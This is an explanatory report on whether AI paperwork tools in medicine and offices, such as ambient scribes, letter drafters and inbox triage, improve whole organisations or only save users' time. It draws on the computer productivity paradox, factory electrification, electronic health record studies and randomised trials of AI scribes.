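# Do AI tools that cut paperwork change how organisations perform, or only save time locally?

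## The tools, and what would count as a change in the system

AI tools for paperwork are programs that write, summarise or sort the text that people at work send one another and keep on file. In a hospital or doctor's surgery, that text includes clinical notes, referral letters, requests to insurers and messages from patients, while in an office it is mostly email and reports. Medicine has adopted these tools unusually fast. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) reported about 60 competing products of just one kind, the ambient AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* cites an expert estimate that about a third of American clinicians have access to one.

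Most hospitals buy AI scribes to relieve exhausted doctors, and for some, getting doctors home earlier is reason enough. But claims that scribes will also shorten waiting lists, lower costs and reduce the number of managers depend on the same saved time. Whether saving time has these effects is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than how long a note takes to write.

### Four tools and who checks them

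To use a scribe, the doctor asks for the patient's consent, starts a recording on a phone or desktop computer, and talks. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) turns the transcript into a note under the usual headings, without the small talk. The recording captures only what people say aloud, so a doctor who listens to an artery and finds nothing has to say so or add it afterwards. The note then goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians write notes, place orders and answer messages. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) followed two versions in the English Midlands, one inside the EHR and one on a phone, from which clinicians copied the text across by hand.

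A letter drafter, often part of the same product, combines the transcript or finished note with facts from the patient's record to produce a referral letter or discharge summary in a set format. Similar software drafts requests for prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer may require before a treatment is given. In an office, an email assistant does the equivalent job by summarising a thread or drafting a reply. The sender reads the draft, may edit it, and sends it, but nobody checks it on the recipient's behalf.

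Inbox triage means sorting incoming messages by urgency and by who should answer them. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* points out that this is tiring even when a team shares one inbox, because somebody still has to read and judge each message. In *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that does the first reading at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Its developers trained it on more than 20,000 messages that experienced triage nurses had annotated. It labels each patient's message using 31 content areas (medications, skin conditions, back pain and so on), with one label for possible emergencies and another for requests that a clerk can settle quickly. Depending on its labels, the message goes to a call-centre clerk, a medical assistant, a pharmacist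 or a physician before it reaches the patient's own doctor. Of the four tools, this is the only one whose ordinary use changes who does the work; the other three try to shorten a job that stays with the same person.

Clinicians are responsible for checking what scribes and letter drafters produce. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and surgeries to make sure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Whether British law treats a product as a medical device depends partly on that review. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, gives worked examples. A product falls outside device law if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions the speakers named, provided a clinician reviews the result.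 An agent that files the transcript itself and orders follow-up tests without asking anyone is a medical device.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported that that ruling dismayed some doctors and patient advocates because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they were not trained to assess. The errors can also create work for others, as when a draft note records a plan to send the patient to a neurologist that the doctor never proposed. "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time," Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News.

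### One patient's path

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61, lives in the United States and has private insurance. She sees her primary care physician because her heart has been racing at night.

Ruth and the physician both work during the visit, while the people in the waiting room wait. Afterwards the physician corrects the draft note and signs it. On a full day, this happens in the evening as after-hours work, meaning record-keeping outside scheduled hours. The billing office is waiting for the note, but Ruth is not.

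The physician wants a cardiologist to see the patient. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Closing the Loop* (2017), an expert panel divided such a referral into nine steps, from the physician's order to the physician's discussion of the specialist's plan with the patient. The referral can stall at any step. At the start, the physician has to choose the right specialist, say how urgent the referral is and ask a clear question. A tool that drafts letters helps with the wording, but the letter can still go to the wrong clinic. Clerical staff often do part of this job. One English medical secretary told Cresswell and colleagues that there could be 50 referral forms, with separate ones for different conditions and parts of the body.

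Next a referral coordinator, a clerk who may work for several doctors, checks whether Ruth's insurer requires prior authorisation and, if so, applies for it. Ruth, the coordinator and the cardiology clinic then wait for the insurer's reviewer to decide, and often nobody can book anything until the answer comes. MGMA, the American association of medical-practice managers, advises practices to look at every new order within 24 hours, because those that leave authorisation work until the end of the week lose patients during the delay.

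At the cardiology clinic, somebody reads the letter and decides whether Ruth needs to come, and how soon. The NHS e-Referral Service's *Referral Assessment Services* sets out a formal procedure for this triage in England. The specialist can book the patient now, accept the referral and leave the booking to administrative staff, or return it to the GP with advice. On a consultant-led pathway, the referral starts the official waiting-time clock, but the specialist cannot complete the triage until the GP's practice has attached the clinical information. A letter drafter could therefore shorten the wait if a practice's letters queue for days before anyone types them, but a practice that already writes them on the spot would gain almost nothing.

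Next, the coordinator or the front desk books the appointment, or Ruth is given a phone number and books it herself. She then waits for a free slot, which may well be the longest wait. Meanwhile she may write to her physician to ask what is happening, and an inbox triage tool will sort that message. At the appointment, a second scribe may record the cardiologist's consultation. The findings go back to the physician, who has to read them, acknowledge them, change the care plan and tell Ruth. Until then she waits again, and her treatment does not change while the letter sits unread in a crowded inbox.

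In the last step, billing, staff at both practices turn the notes into codes and claim from the insurer, and the practices wait for payment. A fuller note can support a higher charge for the same visit. The Peterson Health Technology Institute expects scribes to lead to higher-paying codes, given how American insurers pay, and warns that this may raise spending even where every code is accurate. A patient in England would see no bill, though general practices there also record codes that count towards payments for the quality of care.

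### Coordination cost, local efficiency, system-level change

Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, describe coordination as managing dependencies among activities. In Ruth's path, for example, the triage depends on the letter and the booking depends on the insurer's answer. Coordination cost is the time and money that people spend informing, asking, waiting for and checking on others so that divided work fits together. Writing to the cardiologist about Ruth's heart is a coordination cost, as is the coordinator's third call to the insurer, but listening to her heart is not. Drafting tools directly affect the informing. They reduce the time and money spent on asking, waiting and checking only if quicker or better text spares somebody a question or a delay.

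Local efficiency means less time or cost for the person or unit using the tool, with nothing else changed. System-level change means a change in an outcome that depends on several parties. The two need different measurements:

| | Local efficiency | System-level change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per note or email; after-hours work | Days from referral to appointment, and from appointment to treatment |
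| Output | Letters or messages one person handles in an hour | Referrals that end in a completed visit and an updated care plan |
| Money | Cost of producing one note | Total cost of an episode of care, including the tool and any higher bills |
| People | The user's workload and fatigue | Numbers of secretaries, coordinators and nurses; who does which task |
| Structure | One person's routine | Number of handoffs; layers of management |

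Buyers mostly look at the left-hand column. The Peterson Health Technology Institute listed ten example measures for judging scribes. Seven concerned the clinician, and none of the ten was waiting time or the cost of an episode. One common measure, patient visits per doctor, doesn't fit clearly in either column. If Ruth's physician sees one more patient a day, that office's output rises. But if the extra patients also need a cardiologist and the cardiologist's hours stay the same, the queue Ruth is in gets longer.

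### Two positions

Some people expect the tools to change how whole organisations work. In their view, paperwork slows work between people because teams keep separate records and use different terms. They argue that a good deal of administration and middle management exists to translate between teams, so if translating took less effort, the organisation could be structured differently. *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation* (Choudary, 2026) argues that the main benefit of AI is reducing the effort of "translation" between teams, tools and data. The consultancy Deloitte breaks this effort down into routing work, interpreting signals, aligning decisions and enforcing consistency, and argues that reducing it lets firms merge roles and remove layers of management. Economists also have formal models in which easier communication changes who decides what.

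NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital executives, says that AI scribes in outpatient clinics can help create capacity for additional appointments, which can help reduce waiting times. For that to happen, the minutes saved have to add up to a usable slot, and someone then has to book a patient into it.

The opposing view is that saved minutes get used up where they are saved. A doctor who saves two minutes on a note may listen for longer, answer another message or go home, and none of these moves Ruth up the cardiologist's list. People who hold this view can accept that the saving is real, and that a calmer evening is worth paying for, but they doubt that the benefit reaches the rest of the system. They can point to arrangements, with or without AI, that relieved one group by giving more work to another. DIHI, the health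 innovation institute at Duke University, describes an endocrinology division where a team of nurses began to intercept patients' messages, which spared the physicians' inboxes but moved a substantial workload to the nurses. MGMA blames failed referrals chiefly on steps that nobody is responsible for ("It's an ownership problem"), and a better draft does not make anyone responsible for them. Another precedent is the productivity paradox, the long period when firms spent heavily on information technology without a visible rise in measured productivity.

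Those who expect larger change reply that a technology improves performance only after complementary investment, meaning the changes in process, roles and training that it needs. This is reasonable, but it can also be used to excuse any disappointing result, so it helps to ask which changes an organisation has made and when it expects them to produce results.

So the two camps disagree mostly about whether the time spent on paperwork is what holds up the next person. The answer can differ between clinics, and it is possible to find out.

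### Terms for reading the evidence

The work relative value unit (wRVU) is the US measure of physician output. Longer and more complex services earn more wRVUs. American practices bill each office visit at a level from 1 to 5, depending on its complexity. A doctor's wRVUs can therefore rise through either more visits or higher levels for the same visits. Higher levels for the same visits are a rise in coding intensity, meaning the number and severity of diagnoses and the level of services billed for a given amount of care.

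Difference-in-differences compares the change among users of a tool with the change among non-users over the same period. Suppose users' time per note falls from 10 minutes to 8, while non-users' time falls from 10 to 9.5 because the hospital has also simplified its templates. The estimated saving from the tool is then 1.5 minutes, not 2. The estimate is biased if the tool also affects people who do not have it, which is called a spillover, because the change among non-users then includes some of the tool's effect.

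An intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being given a tool, whether or not the person uses it. If a hospital gives licences to 100 doctors, and 40 use them and save 5 minutes a day each while the other 60 save nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 minutes a day per doctor. A hospital that pays for all 100 licences should plan on that average, although a vendor may prefer to quote the 5 minutes saved by doctors who use the tool.

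### The order of the checks

Someone who hears that a tool has transformed a clinic or a firm can test the claim in stages, each of which depends partly on the one before.

1. How much time does the tool save, against a fair comparison and after the time spent correcting its drafts?
2. Where does that time go: into more visits, longer conversations, other paperwork or free evenings?
3. Does the tool relieve the constraint, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process? On Ruth's path that may be the cardiologist's diary, which a faster referral letter does not touch.
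4. What reaches the people on the other end, in extra reading for the recipient and in higher bills for whoever pays?
5. Do people coordinate differently afterwards, with fewer handoffs or other roles, and did the organisation have to redesign the work to get there?
6. Does any of it show in the accounts of firms, or in the productivity figures of whole economies?

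## What computers and electronic health records did to productivity

Companies often bought office computers to cut administrative costs, but for about two decades economists could not find the savings in the national figures. American hospitals had a similar experience with electronic health records. Optimists about AI drafting tools cite these episodes because computers seem to have raised productivity eventually. Sceptics cite them because the gains took so long and may not yet have reached health care.

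### Solow's remark and the figures behind it

The economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, *We'd better watch out*, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour of work grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2 percent between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Total factor productivity, output relative to labour and capital together, slowed from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent in the period up to 1994.

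The slowdown coincided with the spread of computers, but also with the oil shocks and other changes. Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley, tried to narrow down the cause by measuring the productivity of office and production staff separately. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reports his finding that output per production worker rose by 16.9 percent between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6 percent.

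This evidence is weaker than it looks, because output per office worker can fall even when a firm becomes more productive. For example, a delivery firm might buy scheduling software, hire one clerk to run it and need two fewer truck drivers. It would then make the same deliveries with one fewer person, but its output per clerk would fall.

Brynjolfsson also estimated how large an effect to expect. Firms' stock of information technology was worth about 10 percent of a year's national output. If it earned a 20 percent return, it would have raised output by 2 percent over the thirty years firms took to build it up. That is less than 0.1 percent a year, far too little to detect in a whole economy. The average white-collar worker had about $10,000 of equipment, which at the same return would add $2,000 a year to the output of someone who cost $100,000 in salary and overheads. *The Solow Productivity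 Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists this as one of the common answers to Solow, that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense because they were a small share of the capital stock.

Studies of individual businesses and industries are harder to explain away, and Brynjolfsson's review collected several with disappointing results. Loveman examined 60 business units in manufacturing and estimated that computers had added roughly nothing to output over five years. Morrison and Berndt used government data on all of American manufacturing and estimated that an extra dollar spent on information technology returned about 80 cents. Weill found gains from routine transaction processing but none from spending on things like email.

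Barua, Kriebel and Mukhopadhyay reanalysed Loveman's data using five intermediate measures of performance, such as inventory turnover and product quality. Computers were associated with improvement in three of the five, but the improvements were generally too small to measurably affect return on assets or market share. Sceptics expect a similar result from AI scribes.

### Four explanations and how to test them

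Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. They have different consequences, so researchers can look for evidence of each.

Under the mismeasurement explanation, computers brought benefits that were not captured in the statistics. A shirt maker who uses computers to offer more colours and sizes may please customers and still look less productive than a rival with one colour and one size. Cash machines could lower a bank's measured productivity, because customers who use them write fewer cheques. If this explanation is right, correcting the figures for quality and variety should raise measured productivity, and customers should be willing to pay for the difference. Baily and Gordon found some evidence for this. They identified official practices that understated growth in finance, insurance and real estate, and their corrections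 added 2.3 percent a year to productivity there between 1973 and 1987. Other analysts replied that service had got worse by many measures, and doubted the value of six dozen brands of breakfast cereal. Brynjolfsson thought that mismeasurement might account for most of the gap. Similarly, when a scribe takes the notes in a clinic, the doctor can look at the patient, which improves the visit without increasing the number of visits.

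If lags are the problem, the benefits come late because people and organisations have to learn, and the same investment should earn noticeably more over a long period than over a short one. Many executives in one survey expected to wait as long as five years for a return, and Brynjolfsson's earlier work had found that the strongest effects on organisations took two to three years to appear.

Redistribution occurs when a firm uses computers to take business from its rivals while total output stays the same, as can happen with spending on market research. It shows up as a gain for the firms that spend but none for their industry. Redistribution therefore can't explain Loveman's result, because he found no gain even for the businesses that had bought the computers. A clinic that used a tool to charge insurers more for the same visits would be a clear example of redistribution.

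Another explanation is mismanagement. Managers buy systems that are not worth their cost, or they let the saved effort turn into slack because they never change targets, jobs or incentives. If so, firms with similar spending should get very different results depending on how they organise the work. Cron and Sobol found something like this among 138 medical supply wholesalers, where heavy users of computers tended to perform either very well or very badly. Brynjolfsson added that faster machines can create a bottleneck at each person who has to handle their output, and that more spending on technology will not help until somebody fixes the bottleneck.

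### Why one big motor changed so little

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that we should expect a long delay before a technology as general as the computer raises productivity, and he compared the computer to the electric motor. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates the case and answers critics. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the engineering detail.

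In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Pulleys and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and when the engine broke down, everything could stop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

Many of the first factory owners to use electricity replaced the steam engine with large motors and kept the rest of the machinery. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms and another for 500. This made sense if the mill could get cheap power from a distant river, but it didn't change how the mill worked. Later, factories divided the shafting into shorter sections, each with its own motor, and typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel was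 only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saving lowered the total cost by less than 1 percent.

If a clinic spends 4 percent of its budget on writing letters and a drafting tool halves that work, the direct saving is at most 2 percent of the budget, minus the licence fee.

The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could travel above. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its floor. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those with disappointing results had less reason to report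 them. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had needed several times the power of the old system.

The electrification of American factories took about forty years. They probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machines in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

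Owners had waited partly because it did not pay to scrap serviceable factories full of shafts, and because electricity from the utilities only became much cheaper after about 1914. In the good investment climate of the 1920s, they were building new plants anyway and could design them around the motors.

The motors weren't the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of the motors and these changes in the labour market. David also warns against using this history as a forecast. Computers and motors spread at similar rates in their early years, but that may be a coincidence, and it doesn't guarantee that a surge will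 follow. Some technologies succeed after decades of disappointing results, but others never do.

### Firms that changed the work as well

Some firms brought in computers but kept old ways of working, as early mill owners had done with motors. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a maker of medical products, which they call MacroMed, that bought flexible computer-controlled machines to offer more variety. It also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. But the workers had learned on the old equipment never to stop a machine to change products, and they kept following that rule, so the factory built up large stocks of half-finished goods. The managers eventually started again at a new site with hand-picked young employees. Productivity improved so much that they ordered the windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

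A second case in the same paper is closer to AI drafting because it began with forms. Baxter sold supplies to hospitals, and a large hospital could generate 50,000 purchase orders a year. Baxter's sales representatives wrote these out by hand, at an estimated $25 to $35 each. The company built an electronic ordering system called ASAP to reduce this cost. The system also gave Baxter data on what each hospital had in stock, and Baxter gradually took over the supply operation, from the layout of the stockroom to automatic restocking. Hospitals then carried less stock and ran out less often.

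ASAP cost about $30 million to build and $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 to $15 million a year. Baxter's managers believed the extra sales it brought were worth even more. Some of those sales presumably came at the expense of other suppliers, so part of Baxter's gain was redistribution. The change in the stockrooms, however, reduced the total work, because a task moved from thousands of hospitals to a company that could do it with less effort.

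In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) tested the idea more broadly than two cases can, using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The working-paper version, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), explains the method. The market value of each firm's computers came from a survey company's records of the equipment at about 25,000 sites. Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculated how much each firm's output had grown beyond what its additional labour and ordinary capital could account for. They then checked whether this remainder was larger in firms whose stock of computers had grown faster, first over one year and then over periods of up to seven years.

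Computers made up about 1 percent of the firms' costs, so with a normal return, 10 percent more computers should go with about 0.1 percent more output. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found about that much over one year, but the effect grew over longer periods. In one set of estimates in the working paper, it rose steadily from 0.09 percent over one year to 0.44 percent over seven, and the published article reports contributions up to five times greater over five to seven years. Lags should produce this pattern. The two economists think the extra return came from organisational changes that firms made over several years to go with the computers.

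That interpretation is plausible, but this comparison does not test it directly. Part of the rise may also be statistical, since errors in measuring a firm's computers distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes. The economists tried to correct for these errors, but admitted their methods were "clearly less than ideal". The corrected estimates were higher over short periods and about the same over long ones, so the true delay may be shorter than it appears. But spending on research and development showed no similar rise over time, so not every investment in innovation follows this pattern.

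Other studies looked at how firms were organised. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (working paper 1999, final version 2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, combined data on firms' computer use with a survey of how they organised work. They found that computers complemented broader jobs, more decisions by front-line staff and more self-managing teams, meaning that each made the other more valuable. Both also complemented skilled workers. Investors seem to have valued the combination, since Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (1998), in *Intangible Assets*, found that firms with both heavy computer investment and this kind of organisation had disproportionately higher stock market values.

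A related study by Brynjolfsson and Yang, *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, covered more than 1,000 American firms over eight years and found that each extra dollar of computer capital was associated with up to ten dollars of market value. This is probably because a firm with a dollar's worth of computers usually also has several dollars' worth of training, procedures and know-how that do not appear on its balance sheet. The firm had to pay for those too, so the figure should not be read as a tenfold return on computers. It is also hard to rule out that good managers buy computers, trust their staff and run productive firms, and would have done well with less equipment.

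### The acceleration of the late 1990s, and the doubters

By the time the working paper on the large firms came out, the national figures had improved. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that American productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, about double the average of the previous 25 years. They called this multifactor productivity, another name for total factor productivity, but the number fits output per hour much better. David's figures imply that between 1972 and 1988 output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year and total factor productivity by only about 0.35 percent.

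Many people took the acceleration as the end of Solow's paradox, but the economist Robert Gordon disagreed. He accepted that productivity had grown enormously in the industries that made computers, but saw little evidence of extra growth in the industries that used them. Similarly, an economy can become more productive by making better AI chips and models, even while the hospitals and offices that buy the products work much as they did before.

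Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) renewed the doubts in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, which compared American manufacturing industries that used information technology heavily with those that used it less. Outside computer manufacturing, they found little evidence that heavy users' productivity grew faster than that of lighter users after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did grow faster, total output was falling and employment was falling even faster. If computers had made these industries much more productive, we would expect them to sell more. The study covers only manufacturing, so it can't show what happened in offices, but it weakens the claim that the benefits of computers arrived late and then spread everywhere.

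The firm-level studies and the industry figures are compatible if only some firms reorganised, or if those that did took business from the others. So a hospital could be right to expect a benefit from a well-managed project even if the average hospital gets nothing.

### Electronic health records

The EHR is a closer precedent than the office computer because it is also a tool for clinical paperwork. In a famous forecast, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005), from the research organisation RAND, estimated that the United States could eventually save more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety. Much of the efficiency was to come from shorter hospital stays and from nurses spending less time on administration.

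RAND estimated the potential savings, assuming that nearly all providers would adopt the systems, the systems could exchange records, staff would use them effectively and health care would change in appropriate ways. Each assumption removed a difficulty that had troubled office computing. The savings also depended on how hospitals used the capacity they freed. If patients go home a day earlier, a hospital spends less only if it then staffs fewer beds. If it fills the beds with other patients, it treats more people at a higher total cost. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, objected in 2008 that RAND had estimated what could happen rather than what was likely to happen.

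In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which subsidised the adoption of electronic health records (EHRs). The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid made extra payments to hospitals and doctors who installed certified EHRs and used them in specified ways, and Medicare later reduced its payments to those who did not. The subsidies cost tens of billions of dollars and increased adoption, so that most American hospitals soon had an EHR.

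The predicted savings were hard to find when Kellermann and Jones (2013), also at RAND, revisited the forecast in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology*. Evidence on efficiency and safety was mixed, and annual American health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and the failure of hospitals and practices to redesign how they provided care. In Brynjolfsson's terms, this is a mixture of lags and mismanagement. An institution whose forecast had not come true might be expected to favour this explanation, though that does not make it wrong.

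*The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (Agha, 2014) used Medicare claims for 2.5 million admissions at about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005 to track changes at each hospital after it adopted the technology. Billed charges rose by about 1.3 percent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. There was no sign of savings even five years after adoption, and little effect on deaths, readmissions or harm from drugs. Higher charges can mean more treatment or fuller billing for the same treatment, but neither is the savings that forecasters had promised. The hospitals adopted early, though, and used older software than the subsidies later paid for.

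Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied spending at thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009 and found that operating costs rose at first after hospitals adopted electronic health records. In favourable places, such as cities with many workers skilled in information technology, costs fell after about three years. In unfavourable places they were still higher after six years, so time alone was evidently not enough to bring them down. The average across all hospitals conceals this difference, much as it did among the medical supply wholesalers.

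EHRs changed who did the paperwork. A doctor with a paper chart could write an order or dictate a letter, and a clerk or typist did the rest. With an EHR, the doctor enters the order, fills in the required fields and often types the note as well. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Time Efficiency of Physicians and Nurses* (Poissant, Pereira and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the early time studies. Nurses with computers at the bedside or the ward desk spent roughly a quarter less time on documentation during a shift, but bedside systems increased doctors' documentation time by 17.5 percent. A hospital that measured only its nurses would therefore have recorded a time saving and missed the extra work for doctors.

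Later studies measured how much desk work doctors do. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 percent of the working day face to face with patients and 49 percent on the EHR and other desk work. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) used the software's activity logs for 142 family doctors in Wisconsin. They spent almost six hours of an eleven-hour day in the record, nearly half of it on clerical and administrative tasks. Neither study has comparable data from when doctors used paper records, so neither shows how much of the burden the EHR created. Insurers and regulators were also asking for more documentation over the same years, so some of the work would have come without the EHR.

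### Where AI drafting differs

AI drafting needs little new equipment, which removes one common reason for a long lag. Factory owners had to wait until their old buildings were worth replacing, and hospitals spent years installing the EHR and training people to use it, but an AI scribe can run on a phone that the doctor already owns. If a hospital has used scribes for three years and its waiting times have not changed, equipment doesn't explain the delay. The hospital may still need time to change jobs and procedures. Economists now associate this kind of adjustment with a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

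Drafting tools have another advantage: they remove typing, whereas the EHR added it. With an EHR, doctors often do the extra work, while the benefits go to billing offices, managers and whoever reads the record later. A scribe benefits the doctor at once, so it is much easier to persuade doctors to use one. It is also easier to stop there, because the doctor is satisfied and nobody has a pressing reason to change anything else.

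Where the EHR has already replaced the typist, an AI scribe can't save the typist's wages. It saves a few minutes at a time for a doctor whom the hospital will pay anyway, and those minutes are harder to turn into money or appointments than a whole post. English hospitals that still employ medical secretaries have more room for a direct saving, provided that the secretaries' other work, such as finding the right referral form, also disappears or is given to somebody else.

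In most other ways, the new tools resemble the old ones when they were still disappointing people. A scribe that produces the usual note for the doctor to file in the usual place is like the large motor that turned the old shafts. Baxter gained more than the savings on writing out orders because the electronic orders gave it information it could act on, and because it then took over work from its customers. For a letter drafter to do something similar for Ruth, the cardiology clinic must be able to use what arrives, for example by booking a routine case directly from the structured facts in the letter. If a specialist still has to read every letter and decide, the physician has saved some typing but the clinic works as before.

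## Measuring how much time the tools save

Measuring the time a drafting tool saves means deciding what to time, how to time it, whom to compare users with, and how to count people who have the tool but seldom use it. These decisions explain a good part of the variation in published savings for AI scribes, which range from almost nothing to more than two thirds of documentation time.

The narrowest measure is the time spent writing the note. A wider one covers all work in the electronic health record, including orders and messages, and the widest covers the whole visit or working day. The saving often shrinks as the measure widens, because a doctor who types less may read old results or talk to the patient instead. Note time is enough to choose between two AI scribes, but a hospital that wants to fit in more appointments has to measure the whole day.

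Most American studies measure time using EHR activity logs, which cover thousands of visits cheaply. Some logs count a note as work in progress for as long as its window is open, even if the doctor has stepped away. Others stop the clock after a few seconds without a click or keystroke, so they miss time spent thinking. An observer with a stopwatch avoids both problems, but can follow only a few doctors, who know they are being watched. Asking users costs least, but their answers match the logs poorly.

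The fairest comparison is between people randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Without random assignment, the users are mostly volunteers, who may like technology more than their colleagues do or be further behind with their notes. Comparing doctors with their own past avoids that problem, but the result includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Researchers can report the average saving across everyone given the tool, whether or not they used it (the intention-to-treat effect), or the saving per visit in which somebody used it, which is usually much larger.

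### The randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at UCLA that began in November 2024. The trial randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or a control group that worked as usual. The main outcome was the change in logged note time. Relative to the control group, note time fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 1.8 to 17.2 percent. It fell by 1.7 percent with DAX, but the interval ran from a 9.4 percent fall to a 5.9 percent rise, so DAX may have saved no time.

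AI scribes save little time per note. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, a saving of 41 seconds. Over the same weeks, a control group without scribes got 18 seconds faster, which leaves 23 seconds attributable to Nabla. Comparing Nabla users only with their own past would have nearly doubled the estimated effect. For a physician with 20 visits a day, 23 seconds per note would save less than eight minutes.

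Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If it made no difference to the other visits, it must have cut note time by about a third in the visits where they used it. Physicians used DAX slightly more, in 33.5 percent of visits, so low use doesn't explain why it did worse. The gap between the products is uncertain. The preprint of the trial, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, estimated it at 7.8 percent, with an interval of 0.1 to 15.5 percent.

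Physicians with either scribe also reported feeling better than the control group. On the Mini-Z, a 10-to-50-point questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, they gained 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. Task load fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla on a 400-point scale. Work exhaustion fell by 0.32 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 4, although Nabla's intervals for task load and exhaustion just included zero. So DAX, which saved no measurable time, did at least as much for well-being as Nabla. Physicians may be relieved not to have to remember the whole conversation, even if the note takes just as long. Everyone in the trial also knew which group they were in, so physicians who had wanted a scribe and got one may have answered the surveys more positively.

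*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of an AI scribe called Abridge with 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin. All of them received the scribe, in three waves of about 22 with randomly assigned start dates, so those still waiting served as controls for those who had begun. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports an intention-to-treat reduction in documentation time of 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, with an interval of 10 to 33 minutes.

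Work outside working hours fell by 0.50 hours (30 minutes) a day, but this estimate depended on a few extreme readings. When Afshar and Baumann left out the top 3 percent of observations, the saving shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the most extreme readings for note time hardly changed the estimated saving there. UW Health's announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, said documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day, which matches the less reliable after-hours estimate better than the 22-minute estimate for documentation.

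A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. High work exhaustion affected 56 percent of clinicians without the scribe and 35 percent with it. Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points, too little to count as a meaningful improvement.

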